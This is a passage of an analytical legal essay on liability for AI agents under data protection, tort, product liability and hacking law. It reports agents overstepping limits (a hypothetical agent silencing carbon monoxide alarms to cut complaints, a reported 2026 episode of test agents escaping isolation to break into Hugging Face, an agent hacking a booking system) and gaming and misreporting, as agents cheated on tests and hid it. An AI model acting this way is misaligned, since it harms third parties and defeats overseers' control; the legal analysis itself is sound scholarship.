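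Nair contrasts Colorado with Texas, which since January 2026 has prohibited AI developed or deployed with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. That wording might not cover an agent that favours one group of applicants when nobody intended it to.

### The UK regulator's position on agents

The ICO holds that existing law already governs agents. In October 2026 it said it had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute, after reports that agents had bypassed protections and reached outside systems. Richard Nevinson, its director of technology regulation, said acting with autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Poireault, 2026, *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*).

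In its November report on advertising, the ICO takes the same view of companies starting to use agents to choose audiences and run campaigns. It found that this creates no new set of data protection requirements, though it can change how organisations need to understand and apply the existing ones. An advertiser that lets an agent run its campaign remains responsible for the personal data the agent uses. It also needs evidence of how its suppliers handle data, beyond their labels and contractual promises.

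The ICO can only enforce existing law, so its confidence that the GDPR covers agents is less informative than the questions it still needs to answer. On 8 October it opened a call for evidence, which closed on 20 November. The 37-page document has six themes, including security, accountability and automated decisions, according to *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026). The answers will inform new guidance and a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making, which the ICO will take into account when it enforces the law.

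In *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (2026), Rijo counts 30 requests for evidence. The ICO wants to know what developers should tell deployers to settle who is controller and who is processor. It also asks how logs can support lawful decisions made in several stages, and how to make tamper-evident records that identify the agent behind each action. Such records would help the retailer explain its rejections and help the website firm find out where its customer list went. The ICO concedes that "policy alone can't address many of the challenges" and that organisations will also need technical solutions.

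The law fits less well earlier, when developers train the models inside agents. The ICO spent two years examining leading developers, and ten of them, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, made or promised changes such as clearer information and stronger ways for people to use their rights. But Stan (2026) reports in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* that the regulator says developers still struggle to meet the UK's data protection rules because of how they train models. The ICO has raised the problem with the government because it thinks regulators cannot solve it alone.

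The government's call for evidence lists some of the difficulties that organisations had reported, including finding a lawful basis for using personal data on a large scale, using no more data than necessary and respecting people's rights over their data. For example, a company can delete a customer's row from a database when she asks, but if a model has learned her details from thousands of web pages, the developer may not be able to find them all, or remove them without retraining the model.

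## Negligence and product liability when an agent causes harm

Data protection law covers only some of the harm that agents can do. Someone injured by an agent usually has no contract with the companies behind it, so she must rely on tort law, which compensates people for wrongful harm. Her main options are negligence, which depends on whether the defendant took reasonable care, and product liability, which depends on whether a product was defective.

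Suppose a landlord uses an AI agent to manage maintenance in a block of flats and tells it to reduce complaints. Several tenants complain about carbon monoxide alarms that go off at night. The agent finds it can reach the alarms through the building's control system and switches them off. A month later a faulty boiler poisons a tenant.

The tenant could sue the landlord, the company that built the agent, or the developer of the model inside it. To win a negligence claim, she must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused her harm, that this kind of harm was foreseeable, and that the law compensates for it.

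### Duty and breach

Anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm generally has to take reasonable care, so the tenant should easily establish that the landlord owed her a duty. Whether a duty exists in other situations varies, and *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) finds no overarching duty on firms that deploy agents. A doctor owes her patients a duty because of their relationship, and using an agent does not raise the standard of care she must meet.

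According to Herbosch, developers have a duty to make their software reliable and a duty to give users adequate instructions. But the tenant bought nothing from the model's developer. In the United States, a judge decides whether a duty exists, sometimes before the parties have exchanged much evidence. If the judge finds no duty, the tenant may lose without seeing the developer's safety tests. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, identifies duty as the most urgent point for reform. It proposes that courts recognise duties by clear categories in personal injury cases and leave the detailed facts to later stages.

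When an agent switches off an alarm, the law cannot hold the software at fault, so a court has to look for the breach in what people did beforehand. Herbosch would ask whether the landlord chose an agent suited to the task, supervised it sensibly and had good reason to keep relying on it. The landlord would struggle to explain why an agent that handles complaints could control safety equipment.

Human approval is not always a good defence. A caretaker who must approve hundreds of harmless requests a day will probably stop reading them, a problem researchers call "alert fatigue". Herbosch suggests relaxing the standard of care slightly for people doing such repetitive checks. That seems fair to the caretaker, but the landlord could have asked for his approval only when safety was at stake.

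If the caretaker himself had carelessly switched off the alarms, the landlord would normally have to pay, however well it had trained him, because employers are liable for their employees' negligence at work. No such rule clearly applies to software. A landlord that replaces its caretaker with an agent might therefore pay for fewer accidents, even if the agent makes the same mistakes. Craig's point about copyright, that identical wording can have unequal effects, also applies here.

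The standard for developers is less clear. Every agent makes errors, so an error does not prove carelessness. No single measure shows whether an agent is good enough either. For example, a medical tool that misses fewer tumours may lead to more unnecessary tests for healthy patients. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz warns that conduct that seems reasonable today may look negligent once industry standards are established, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). Herbosch adds that where agents outperform people, it may eventually be negligent not to use one.

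### How much care is reasonable?

In *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Courts apply this test loosely, but some invented figures illustrate it.

Suppose the landlord's agent has a 4 per cent chance each year of poisoning a tenant, which would cause $2 million of harm. Requiring an engineer to approve any change to safety equipment would cut the chance to 1 per cent, preventing an average of $60,000 of harm a year (3 per cent of $2 million). Omitting this precaution is negligent if the engineer costs $50,000 a year but not if she costs $90,000.

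| | Engineer costs $50,000 a year | Engineer costs $90,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Is it negligent to do without her? | Yes | No |
| Average yearly harm if the landlord takes reasonable care | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| Who bears that harm under negligence? | The tenants | The tenants |
| Who bears it under strict liability? | The landlord | The landlord |

Strict liability would not change the landlord's decision about the engineer. If she costs $50,000, hiring her reduces the landlord's total yearly cost from $80,000 to $70,000. If she costs $90,000, hiring her raises it to $110,000. Strict liability would change who pays when the landlord has acted reasonably. Under negligence, a tenant who is poisoned despite the engineer's checks bears the whole $2 million loss herself.

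Strict liability can also affect whether the landlord uses an agent at all. Suppose the agent saves the landlord $60,000 a year in other costs. With the cheaper engineer, the landlord gains $10,000 a year under negligence, while its tenants face an average loss of $20,000. Under strict liability, the agent would cost the landlord more than it saved, so the landlord would stop using it.

Another advantage of strict liability is that courts don't have to estimate these probabilities, which is hard when developers replace their models every few months. However, the calculation leaves out benefits to other people. According to an article in Lawfare, self-driving cars may eventually reduce accidents for everyone, a benefit worth more than their early buyers will pay. Imposing liability too readily could delay that benefit. This is a good reason to be cautious about imposing liability for self-driving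 cars, but an agent that handles complaints benefits people other than its buyers much less.

### Was the harm foreseeable?

Nobody at the model's developer knew that this landlord's alarms were connected to its control system, or that the agent would treat silencing them as a way to reduce complaints. The Institute for Law & AI expects developers to argue that a harm was unforeseeable because the path to it was novel, complex or obscure. Osmond and Jego claim that an agent's intermediate actions are inherently unforeseeable, which would support that argument.

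The foreseeability test in negligence requires only that the defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole surrounded by paraffin lamps. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole and was burned in an explosion that nobody could have predicted. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, allowed his claim because burns from a lamp were foreseeable. Herbosch applies the same principle to agents, arguing that a deployer knows its agent will make errors and can usually predict the kind of damage they will do.

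The outcome depends on how broadly a court describes the kind of harm. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a cover slipped into a vat of molten chemicals at a factory, and an unexpected reaction made the liquid erupt and injure a worker. The English Court of Appeal rejected his claim because, although a splash was foreseeable, it considered an eruption a different kind of accident.

A landlord can foresee that an agent might interfere with safety equipment it can control, but it is much harder to foresee that the agent would silence carbon monoxide alarms to reduce complaints. If a court asks only whether an agent might do something harmful, the answer is always yes, and foreseeability no longer limits liability. Interference with safety equipment seems the right description of the risk in the landlord's case, because it identifies a danger the landlord could have guarded against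 without predicting the agent's plan.

Herbosch's argument relied on AI systems having specific tasks and failing in recognisable ways, as when a car crashes or a scanner misses a tumour. He conceded in 2025 that this might change as agents became more autonomous. Consumer assistants now handle many kinds of task, so they can fail in more varied ways. But each public incident makes similar ones easier to foresee. After the experiments with vending-machine agents, a developer would struggle to argue that an agent's foolish purchase was unforeseeable.

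The Institute for Law & AI argues that agents are opaque and unpredictable partly because developers chose accuracy and efficiency over systems that people can interpret. It would therefore relax the foreseeability requirement where that requirement usually prevents claimants from winning. The argument is persuasive if a developer could have made its agent more predictable at modest cost. If nobody knew how to build an equally capable agent that was easier to predict, the developer's only real alternative was not to release its agent.

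### Proving causation

The tenant must also prove that she would probably have avoided the injury if the defendant had taken care. In the invented example, the engineer would have cut the yearly risk of poisoning from 4 per cent to 1 per cent, so if a poisoning happens without the engineer, there is a 75 per cent chance that the engineer would have prevented it. That is enough, because a civil claimant generally has to show only that something is more likely than not.

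Suppose instead that the engineer would have cut the risk only to 2.5 per cent. She would still prevent an average of $30,000 of harm a year, so doing without her is negligent if she costs $10,000. But the chance that she would have saved this tenant is only 37.5 per cent, so the tenant loses unless other evidence, such as a log, shows that she would have noticed this particular change. A landlord could therefore be negligent in this way for years without paying damages.

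In some medical cases, courts compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery. A similar rule would give the tenant 37.5 per cent of $2 million, or $750,000. Herbosch thinks courts should apply this approach when doctors use AI, but he notes that victims in other fields would still have difficulty.

Causation is even harder to prove against the developer. Well-trained agents also fail sometimes, so the tenant would have to show that better training would have prevented this failure. *Acting with AI* (2026) contrasts agents with a model that drafts an email for someone who then decides whether to send it. The chain of events is short and easy to follow with the email, but it can be long, branching and partly opaque with an agent.

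Courts can sometimes infer fault without understanding how a model works. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, gives the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light. A court could reasonably draw the same inference if an agent silenced a safety alarm, but less easily if it chose the one of two repairs that turned out worse.

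The landlord's carelessness does not necessarily excuse the developer either. Herbosch explains that a company can be liable for negligently enabling someone else's negligence, for example by selling an agent without warning that it may change settings nobody mentioned.

### Losses without injury

Many mistakes by agents do not injure anyone. Axios describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. Negligence law offers that customer little because it often does not compensate for purely financial loss, which American product liability law consistently excludes.

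The same limit affects the customers on the list that the website agent copied. If a fraudster obtains the list and tricks one of them into sending money, her loss is financial. In the EU and the UK, the GDPR gives her a separate right to compensation from the controller. Elsewhere she may have to find a consumer or privacy statute that applies.

Courts limit claims for financial loss partly because a single mistake can affect a huge number of people. That concern is stronger for agents, since one faulty update can reach millions of accounts. But the limit also weakens a developer's incentive to prevent errors that cost each user $30, even though the total loss could be very large.

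### Agents as products in American law

Product liability looks more promising for a tenant who cannot find out how the developer behaved. She would first have to persuade a court that the agent is a product, because courts have traditionally applied product liability to physical goods and have sometimes treated software as a service. Herbosch expects courts to treat agents as products. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* reports that in *Garcia v. Character.AI* a court let a product liability claim proceed against the developer of a chatbot. The AI LEAD Act, a bill published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, would settle the question by defining an AI system as a product.

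The second problem she raises is that American product liability is often not strict. If a product departs from its intended design, for instance because of a faulty sensor, the maker is liable however careful it was. But an agent that makes a bad choice may be working as designed. Many courts would then ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, which is close to the weighing of costs and benefits in negligence.

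Herbosch proposes treating poor training data as a manufacturing defect, which would often make the developer strictly liable. No established case law supports this proposal, and it would not help the tenant if the agent's training was adequate and the fault lay in its access to the alarms. The tenant could also argue that the developer failed to warn of the danger, but according to Herbosch, an adequate warning to the landlord might protect the developer even if the tenant never saw it.

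### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU's Directive 2024/2853 makes product liability claims easier. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and replaces a directive from 1985. Software counts as a product whether a company installs it on a device or supplies it through the cloud, although free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially. The maker of a defective component, such as the model inside an agent, can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product. A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control and then supplies it also counts as a manufacturer.

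The tenant would not have to prove that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning or acquire new features after release. A recital adds that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A developer therefore cannot escape liability just by showing that its agent caused the harm in a new way.

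The timing of the defect also matters less. A manufacturer is normally not liable if the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. It cannot use this defence if the defect came from an update under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

The directive also deals with evidence. If the tenant can show that her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective in any of three situations:

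- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- The product obviously malfunctioned during foreseeable use.

A court must presume causation if the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect. If technical complexity makes the defect or causation excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure, the tenant only has to show that it is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

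These rules would help the tenant obtain the instructions given to the agent and the records of what it did. But a court can order a company to disclose only evidence it has, so a developer that kept no logs may have little to hand over. She would then have to rely on the rule about excessive difficulty, and a court might not find her claim likely.

The directive protects only individuals. It covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, except property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes. It does not cover purely financial loss, and a breach of privacy or an act of discrimination does not trigger liability by itself. The unwanted shirt, the café chain's 10,000 mugs and the copied customer list are therefore matters for other laws.

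A manufacturer can also defend itself by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, though member states may restrict this defence. Developers could use it to raise foreseeability again, but the test is less favourable to them because it depends on what anyone could have discovered, not on what one company expected.

A landlord that uses an agent is not normally a manufacturer, so the tenant's claim against it would still depend on national law. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier, partly by presuming a causal link in some cases. It announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed the Italian MEP Brando Benifei about the gaps the withdrawal left and the case for a new European approach.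 The clearest gap is in claims against deployers, where a victim may be unable to prove causation without the evidence rules that apply to claims against manufacturers.

### California's AB 316 and the CLAIM Act

California made a much smaller change with AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026. The statute prevents any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) report in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* that a white paper from Stanford's CodeX centre similarly concludes that autonomy should not by itself leave a gap in responsibility.

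AB 316 applies only to AI, but its purpose is to keep general law effective. It does not create strict liability, and it lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The model's developer could not defend itself in a California court by claiming that the agent acted autonomously. It could still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did, which may have much the same effect. Even without such a statute, the tribunal in *Moffatt v Air Canada* rejected the idea that a chatbot is a separate legal entity. AB 316 seems useful mainly because claimants no longer have to argue the point.

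Srinivasan (2026) objects that AB 316 assumes a simple chain of developer, deployer and user. Suppose the landlord's agent had asked a security company's agent to silence the alarms. AB 316 would stop the landlord and the security company from blaming the software, but they could still blame each other. Srinivasan wants legislators to require systems for tracing actions between agents, so that courts don't have to improvise. Such systems would address the tenant's problem of proof more directly than a ban on one defence.

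Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a larger change in October 2026. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that her draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that developers would be liable for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Someone poisoned despite a developer's sensible precautions could then recover her loss.

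American courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable on their own. They already impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, when a serious danger remains despite reasonable care and the activity is uncommon. Assistants with millions of users are hard to describe as uncommon. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts would probably not impose strict liability on AI makers if the courts saw AI as socially useful.

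A legislature could limit strict liability to the most serious dangers. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, proposes strict liability only for catastrophic harm from frontier models. This limit would avoid discouraging ordinary uses of agents, but the tenant would probably still have to prove negligence or a defect.

The model's developer can make its system safer for every customer and include the cost of liability in its prices. But if the developer always paid, the landlord who connected the agent to the alarms would have less reason to be careful. Strict liability for developers would work better if they could recover part of the cost from careless deployers.

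### Is existing liability law enough?

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new AI rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", according to Stanciuc. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, think existing liability laws would be more effective than new rules. Dickinson and ICLE make a similar case for general law. A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to look for precautions that no regulator has thought of.

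However, Bessent's statement describes strict liability, while existing law mostly requires a claimant to prove carelessness or an unreasonable design. The tenant might also fail to prove that the model's developer owed her a duty. If Bessent wants creators to pay for whatever their systems do, the CLAIM Act is closer to his position than current law is. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Eastland that it is still legally unsettled whether AI companies have a duty to make their models safe, or whether users share responsibility for the instructions they give. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, wants Congress to legislate, which puts him at odds with the White House.

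Herbosch gives better support for existing doctrine. His answer on foreseeability works for the tenant, and courts have dealt with uncertain causation before. But he does not think the doctrine always produces the right result. He argues that developers should normally be strictly liable, unless a deployer made an informed choice to accept the risk or much of the benefit goes to society. He also acknowledges that product liability does not cover financial loss. His view that tort law needs only targeted changes is therefore compatible with a statute like the CLAIM Act.

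Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, is more doubtful. According to Stanciuc, he thinks an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". This is accurate for harm that occurs after everyone has taken reasonable care, such as the $20,000 or $80,000 a year in the invented example, but it would be too broad as a description of negligence, since the tenant has a good claim against the landlord. Donald Hawthorne of the law firm Carter Ledyard similarly asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is an adequate framework if care cannot remove the risk to third parties.

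In The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, Weil argued that liability, the approach Bessent prefers, may be the best tool for governing AI. He proposes, among other measures, punitive damages, which exceed the claimant's loss, to make developers account for disasters too large for them to pay for afterwards. He and Bessent disagree mainly about whether the law already makes developers pay enough.

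Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that essential gaps remain, especially for model developers. The tenant's case supports her, because duty and causation are harder to prove against the developer than against the landlord. The EU directive narrows this gap by making component makers liable for defects. In the United States, Ramakrishnan notes that product liability may not apply at all if a developer uses an agent only internally. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, for example, the agents were taking part in OpenAI's own evaluation, and OpenAI had not sold them to anyone.

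## The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and the law on hacking

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, though nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack it. If a group of people had broken in, prosecutors would have treated it as an ordinary hacking case.

In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports the figures that Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gave a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents, roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. Painter said the agents had also found ways to cheat on the tests and spent days trying to hide it.

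The intrusion lasted about two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets and seemed to be looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. In a report on 26 August, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had escaped controls meant to isolate them from the internet and had also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

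After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found that its models had also entered the systems of three outside organisations.

### Access without authorisation

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA) is the main federal hacking law in the United States. Most of its important offences involve accessing a "protected computer" without authorisation, which includes almost any machine connected to the internet. The Act applies only to computers, and Dickinson uses it as a case study in the dangers of technology-specific law. But it is neutral about how an intruder gets in and what software she uses.

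Hugging Face had not given OpenAI's agents permission to enter its internal systems, so their access was clearly unauthorised. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026), a human who knowingly did the same would have committed a crime. Above the Law's *OpenAI’s New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* goes further and says that OpenAI's own announcement describes every element of a CFAA violation.

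The Act's definition of "person" covers individuals, companies and other legal entities, but not software. A prosecutor would therefore have to treat the agents' access as OpenAI's. This is straightforward when a thief writes a program to break into a bank, because the program does what the thief wants. But OpenAI wanted its agents to hack only the targets in the test.

### The missing intention

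Each offence in the Act requires a particular state of mind. The table sets out the five most relevant ones.

| Offence | State of mind about the access | State of mind about the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information | Intentional | None required |
| Computer fraud | Knowing | Intent to defraud |
| Sending harmful code | No access required, but the sender must knowingly transmit the code | Intentional damage |
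| Reckless damage | Intentional | Reckless |
| Causing damage and loss | Intentional | None required |

Nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI intended the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems, to defraud the company or to damage its computers. Without evidence of such intent, a prosecutor would struggle to prove any of the five.

Johnson (2026) reports in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that Justice Department policy adds another difficulty, because prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time of the access, the facts that made it unauthorised. OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control of the agents until Hugging Face told it about the attack. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not look to the CFAA for a charge "as the statute exists today".

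Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, are more optimistic about the offence of reckless damage. They argue that a company might be reckless if it told a highly capable model to exploit software weaknesses, deliberately disabled its safeguards and left it a restricted link to the internet. Hannes Cools, a social scientist quoted in WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, points out that switching off safeguards is a human decision. That decision is good evidence that OpenAI took a serious risk. But the CFAA offence requires recklessness only about the damage, and the access that caused it must still be intentional.

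In both precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite, the defendant intended to access the computers but not to damage them. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself across the early internet and disabled thousands of computers. An appeal court upheld his conviction in 1991 although he had meant only for the program to enter other people's computers, not to do damage. In *Bowen v. Porsche*, a 2021 case, a court let a car owner sue over unintended damage from a remote software update, for which Porsche had deliberately accessed the car. To convict OpenAI, a court would have to extend these cases to cover unintended access.

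In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases against anyone who uses AI to access computers illegally. The order may lead to more investigations, but it cannot change what prosecutors have to prove.

### Whether past incidents supply knowledge

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company whose agents did this could plead ignorance. He thinks that after a second or third incident, another would be "at a minimum knowing". According to California's lawsuit against OpenAI, the company has acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing.

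His argument is strongest for large tests. Suppose a developer knows that one agent in 1,000 will try to enter an outside system. If it runs 10,000 agents, it should expect about ten attempts and can be almost certain of at least one. But criminal courts usually ask what a defendant knew about a particular act. A large construction company may be almost certain that someone will die on one of its sites in the next 20 years, yet no court would convict it of knowingly killing that person. Past incidents are better evidence of recklessness (consciously ignoring a serious risk) than of knowledge.

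A prosecutor could also allege wilful blindness, which American courts treat as knowledge. The defendant must have believed that a fact was very probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. California alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. Employees who suspected an escape and chose not to look might have been wilfully blind, but any who simply missed the signs were at most careless.

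Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record the risk assessment behind any decision to reduce safeguards, because the record can help rebut a charge of recklessness. But if the assessment predicted an escape, the record would also prove that the company knew of the risk.

The same questions arise for deployers. A criminal who tells an agent to break into a company plainly intends the access. The Australian whose agent allegedly hacked a fitness booking system had asked it only for a place in a class. Under a law like the CFAA, he could argue that he never intended a break-in. That defence would be much weaker if he had watched the agent attack the system and let it continue.

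Victims can bring civil claims under the CFAA, but they must show that someone violated it. Congress also excluded claims for the negligent design of software, which is probably the most natural complaint about an agent that escapes a test. On 29 September 2026 a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law instead. That law covers anyone who "causes" a computer to be accessed, which fits a company acting through software better than the federal wording does, but it too requires the defendant to act knowingly. The group wants an injunction rather than damages, and OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", according to Liu.

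### When the user agrees and the website does not

Intent is much easier to prove against Perplexity, the AI company that Amazon sued in November 2025. Perplexity designed the agent in its browser, Comet, to log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop for her. The dispute is about whether the agent's access was authorised. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep the agent off its site and accused it of disguising the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity argued that an agent working for a customer should have the same access as the customer.

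In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal court in San Francisco, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. She found strong evidence that Comet entered password-protected accounts with the user's permission but without Amazon's authorisation, and she thought Amazon was likely to win under both the CFAA and the Californian law. The federal appeal court temporarily suspended her order later that month while Perplexity challenged it. A preliminary injunction is based only on a prediction of the final result, but this one means that a user's consent may not be enough to make access lawful.

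The same appeal court had taken a similar view in 2016, in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. Power ran a website that brought together people's accounts on several social networks. It had its users' permission to enter their Facebook accounts, but it kept entering them after Facebook told it to stop, and the court held that this broke the Act. The court said a bank could turn away a man who arrived carrying a shotgun, even if he had a friend's permission to fetch her jewellery from a safe deposit box there.

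Breaching a website's terms of use may not by itself violate the CFAA. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court decided that a police officer had not broken the CFAA when he looked up a number plate for money, because he was entitled to use the database. The Court asked whether the "gates" to the information were up or down for him, but left open whether a contract can close them or whether that takes a technical barrier. Amazon's case is stronger than one based only on terms of use because it made demands directly to Perplexity.

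If Judge Chesney's approach survives, a website's owner can decide which agents its customers may use. This lets a shop exclude an agent that handles passwords carelessly. But Amazon earns money from advertisements that an agent can ignore, so it also has a commercial reason to exclude agents. A customer who asks her son to log in and order a kettle runs no risk under a hacking statute, but if she asks an agent instead, the company behind it might be at risk once Amazon has objected. Craig warned about this kind of unequal effect.

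Where the agent runs also matters. If a customer installs an agent on her own computer and its developer never connects to Amazon, it is harder to say that the developer accessed anything, and Amazon might have to sue its own customers instead.

### Unfair practices and public nuisance

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 without relying on a hacking offence. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* contains two claims. The first is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the second is for public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights that a community shares.

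Neither requires the state to prove that OpenAI intended the break-in. The complaint describes the attack as "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. This resembles a negligence argument, but California doesn't need to show that OpenAI owed Hugging Face a duty of care.

The state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public by promising strict control and constant oversight of its experiments, and by publicly disclosing only 27 of the incidents it had acknowledged to investigators. This claim seems the easiest to fit within existing law, since a court can compare what OpenAI said with what it knew. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified.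 That may be a fair complaint about selective enforcement, but it also makes the problem harder for OpenAI to call unforeseeable.

The nuisance claim is more ambitious, because the agents broke into one company and the state has to connect that to a right shared by the public. Boone reports that Bonta cites the risk to critical infrastructure and institutions. Courts have disagreed about extending nuisance law in this way. In 2017 a California appeal court used it to hold paint manufacturers responsible for lead paint in homes, because they had promoted the paint knowing it was dangerous. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court refused to apply it to a company that sold opioids. If California wins, nuisance law will cover break-ins by AI agents, but developers will have had little warning of what it required.

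The civil penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents once against each of the two OpenAI organisations named in the suit, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for a company of OpenAI's size. Counting each misled customer as a violation could produce a much larger total. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and court orders that would change how the company works. Those orders could matter more than the penalties, because they could let a judge supervise OpenAI's testing without a new statute.

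The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has a similar power over unfair and deceptive practices nationwide. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and if its benefits do not outweigh that injury. The FTC has long used this power against companies whose poor security let hackers take customers' data. Johnson reports that some experts want the FTC to treat unauthorised hacking by AI agents as an unfair practice.

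This approach avoids the problem of intent, but the FTC would have to show an injury to consumers, and the direct victim here was another technology company. The FTC also generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of the general ban. It usually has to obtain an order first, and can then seek penalties if the company violates that order.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a bill on 1 October 2026 that addresses intent directly. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would make both operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes it as an amendment to the CFAA with three main parts:

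- An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking. Roll Call reports Hawley's plan more simply, as liability for "reckless deployment".
- A developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent was able to hack.
- The US attorney general and state attorneys general could take action against operators and developers who commit, attempt or conspire in hacking offences.

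Murphy said that executives could go to prison. The CFAA already allows up to five years for a first offence of recklessly causing serious damage.

Under this bill, OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that its agents could hack, because it was testing that ability. The case would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable. A prosecutor could ask why the test environment had any outside connection and why nobody noticed the escape sooner. The prosecutor wouldn't have to show that anyone wanted the agents to reach Hugging Face.

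"Should have known" is a negligence standard, which is an unusual basis for a serious crime. American courts normally assume that Congress means to require a guilty state of mind unless it clearly provides otherwise. Under the bill, an engineer who honestly believed that a test was secure could face prosecution if a reasonable engineer would have known it was not. That standard seems acceptable for a civil claim but is much harder to justify for a prison sentence. Congress could keep the negligence standard for damages and require recklessness for criminal liability.

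The bill looks more like a patch to the CFAA than a new regime, since it keeps that law's ideas of unauthorised access and damage and does not create a licence, a regulator or a test before release. But it is capability-specific, because the developer's duty depends on whether its agent can hack. This trigger may exclude very few advanced agents, since those that write and run software well can often find security holes too. The bill's effect would then depend mostly on how courts interpret "reasonable safeguards" in each case. That would be especially hard for models that anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards.

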